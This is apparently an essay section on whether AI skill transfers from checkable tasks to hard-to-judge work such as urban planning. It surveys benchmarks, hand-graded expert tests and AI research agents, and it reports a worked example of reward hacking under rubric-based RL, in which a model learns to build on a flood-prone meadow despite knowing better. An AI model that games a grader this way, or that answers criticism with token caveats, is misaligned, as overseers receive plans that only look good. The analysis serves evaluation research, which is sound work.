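An early version of this idea was weak-to-strong generalization, which OpenAI researchers tested in 2023. They trained a strong model on labels from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI that knows more than they do. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model would get 90% if it trained on correct labels. If the strong model gets 75% after training on the weak model's labels, it has recovered half of the gap. Strong models usually outperformed their supervisors but did not recover the whole gap. *Can AI agents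 conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a later project in which AI agents worked on improving this kind of training and made more progress than a human comparison group.

The researchers needed the correct answers to measure the gap. For a city plan, nobody knows what a score of 90% would look like, so a city could not tell whether its model had recovered half of the gap or none of it.

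Other work has extended training to more subjects. Gunjal and colleagues cite General-Reasoner, a 2025 project that trained models on 200,000 questions in fields including physics, finance and policy. Its models gained ten percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study that used verifiable rewards for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. These results are encouraging, although MMLU-Pro has an answer key.

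*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that improvements in AI writing may be weak evidence that training on checkable tasks improves fuzzy ones. Readers can judge writing reasonably well, so developers can train on their feedback directly, and this may explain the improvements better than transfer does. On a task where people's judgements are systematically wrong, developers can neither train directly nor measure whether a skill has transferred. They would need either a theory that predicts transfer or a better way to judge the final task.

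A partial solution is to test transfer on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts cannot. For example, a city could train a model using only the judgements of people who know nothing about drainage, then ask hydrologists to check its plans. If the plans had better drainage than the judges could have recognized, some of the model's skill would have come from something other than their judgements. The test would provide good evidence about faults that hydrologists know, but not about faults they also miss.

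### Is AI only improving at tasks with clear answers?

In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd argues that AI is "just a couple of years behind on harder-to-verify tasks". He thinks verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on these tasks but take longer. He also thinks skills transfer from easier tasks to harder ones. He expects four more years of current trends to produce AI that is superhuman at many hard-to-verify tasks. He accepts that conceptual reasoning, creative writing and choosing good research questions may be improving more slowly than average.

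The philosopher Toby Ord argued in June 2026 that less skill would transfer and that progress on such tasks would level off at a lower point. One reason to expect this is that models learn little from RL on long attempts graded only as pass or fail, and what they do learn may apply only to that kind of task. Another is that models lack practice on tasks like building districts.

A delay and a plateau can look the same at first. Suppose a model's planning ability improves by 7.5 points every year. It gains 15 points in two years and 45 in six. If instead it improves by 10 points in the first year and the gain halves each year after that, it still gains 15 points in two years, but fewer than 20 in six. Gains over a couple of years therefore cannot settle the disagreement.

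Todd's evidence covers many abilities, but what determines the score differs from test to test.

| Ability | Progress that Todd reports | What determines the score |
|---|---|---|
| Judging arguments in philosophy and AI safety | On course to match experts in early 2028 | Agreement with experts' scores |
| Designing AI experiments | Faster improvement since early 2026 | The result achieved with a given amount of computing |
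| Legal work | None of the tasks completed in March 2026, about 16% in November | The benchmark's standard for a completed task |
| Creative writing | Readers preferred AI text to famous authors' over half the time | Readers' preferences |

The test of experimental design is the hardest to game because a better experiment produces a measurably better result, which also makes it closer to a checkable task than to city planning. Readers' preferences are a sensible measure of writing meant to be enjoyed, but a weaker measure of a book's accuracy.

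The test of arguments can show that models are catching up with experts, but not that they can spot flaws experts miss, because it scores models on how closely they agree with experts. Suppose experts all overlook a flaw in an argument and give it 8 out of 10 when it deserves 5. A model that notices the flaw and gives the argument 5 loses marks, while one that repeats the experts' mistake gets full marks.

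Pass-or-fail grading can also hide progress. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a test in which 12 models from a three-year period tried to reproduce a piece of research. Finer grading revealed years of steady progress before what had looked like sudden success. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that an automatic check would have had nothing to grade.

Todd has strong evidence that AI is improving at more than mathematics and programming. The evidence is much weaker for tasks on which expert judges share a blind spot, because most of the tests behind it treat human judgement as the correct answer.

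### Experts grading AI work by hand

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye explain that ordinary benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them. An Epoch researcher had earlier tried to automate his own tasks, and the AI failed all of them. By October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% on the group's rubric.

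The next round, which Hong (2026) described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, covered six models. Staff graded the work by hand, and no model met the standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they roughly tie on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

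These results support parts of both positions. Scores on real work have risen quickly, as Todd would expect, yet models with similar benchmark scores differed by 17 points when people examined their work closely. The models also rated their own output above better human work. If a similar model graded a planning system during training, the system could earn a high reward for plans that merely resemble what the grader would have drawn.

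Kirgis and colleagues tested AI on more open-ended work. They took the main research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. They had spent months on the same questions, so they were well placed to notice subtle mistakes.

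The agents did all of the engineering and proposed ideas similar to the authors' own. But they abandoned promising ideas after small, weak experiments, and one stopped exploring after five of its planned 42 hours. The authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. The study covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, which might have made them harsher.

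The agents also asked AI reviewers for feedback. Over 15 rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later found. If models can recognize bad research better than they can avoid it, developers could use their reviews as a reward. But a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right about both papers. To test whether the AI reviewers can tell good papers from bad, researchers would have to include some good ones, just as a city that plants flaws in some plans needs unaltered plans for comparison.

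The AI reviewers also listed the most serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. A planning system warned about floods could similarly add a paragraph on flood risk but leave the houses on the meadow.

### Tests of language models on urban planning

*UrbanPlanBench* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 300 multiple-choice questions based on China's qualifying exam for planners. Passing requires at least 60% in each of three subjects, and only about 10% of candidates pass each year. One model, Qwen2-70B, passed, scoring 62%, 71% and 64%. All of the models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

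*Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (2026), by Deng, Zhu and colleagues, introduced UPBench, which has 405 questions at five levels of difficulty, from remembering facts to evaluating situations. The researchers left out a sixth level, which tests the ability to create something new, so no model had to draw up a plan. They tested mostly small models. In the Chinese version, Qwen3-32B scored 97.5% on remembering and 39.5% on evaluating.

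That gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model knows facts but lacks judgement, because a low score on the "evaluate" questions may reflect a weak memory for terms. The example that Deng and colleagues give for this level describes a city with several loosely connected centres and asks for the name of the theory, the "multiple nuclei model". Knowing that term doesn't ensure that a planner will put the school in the right place.

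Other tests involve more practical work. *Towards Urban General Intelligence* (2024) describes two, LLM-UrbanPlan and USTBench. Zhang and colleagues also built a set of planning tasks to test CityPlanner.

| Test | What the model does | What determines the score |
|---|---|---|
| UrbanPlanBench | Answers 300 exam questions | An answer key |
| UPBench | Answers 405 questions about planning | Model answers, an AI grader and five experts |
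| LLM-UrbanPlan | Does 556 tasks, such as writing documents and analysing data | Automatic checks and human ratings |
| USTBench | Makes forecasts and decisions, such as where to put roads | Numerical measures for each task |
| CityPlanner's test | Completes 5,670 planning tasks in Chinese cities | A program that scores the plan |

UrbanPlanBench and UPBench measure knowledge of planning. The last two tests assess decisions or plans, but their numerical scores can leave out the same things as a hand-written reward. None of the five compares a model's plan with what happened after people built it. A city could add a useful test by copying the method of Kirgis and colleagues. It could give a model the site and requirements of an unpublished plan that its planners had spent months on, then have those planners review the model's plan.

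### Knowing better and being rewarded for worse

A perfect score on every knowledge test would not show that a model will produce good plans after training. A model may know that the meadow floods and still learn to build on it if plans that do so get higher rewards. The opening challenge to the 2018 argument is right that a training signal need not teach everything, since RL can bring out what a model already knows. But RL also changes how likely the model is to do each of the things it can do.

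*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a grader's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias while quality stays the same or falls. The training objective also includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best policy for the objective gives each plan a probability proportional to

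(its probability before training) × e^(score/β).

Suppose the starting model has learned about floods and chooses plan A, which builds on the meadow, only 10% of the time, and otherwise chooses plan B. In the rubric scores above, plan A gets 0.16 more than plan B under the original rubric because its journeys are shorter, but 0.07 less under the corrected rubric, which requires an open meadow.

| Rubric | Strength of the penalty (β) | Plans that build on the meadow after training |
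|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 36% |
| Original | 0.05 | 74% |
| Original | 0.02 | 99.7% |
| Corrected | 0.05 | 3% |

The model has the same knowledge of floods in every row. With a strong penalty, that knowledge still has some influence on the result, so light training on a rough rubric may do little harm, but with a weak penalty the result depends almost entirely on the rubric. Broad knowledge therefore helps most when developers use it to write a better rubric or stop training before it is overridden.

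A city can check for this failure by keeping a copy of the model from before this training and having it criticize the trained model's plans without seeing the rubric. Suppose the copy identifies a flood risk in 10 of 100 plans at the start of training and in 74 of 100 later, while the reward rises. The city would then know that training had taught the model to ignore a problem the original could detect. If the copy finds no problems, the plans may be good, or they may have a fault that nobody had written about when the model was pretrained.
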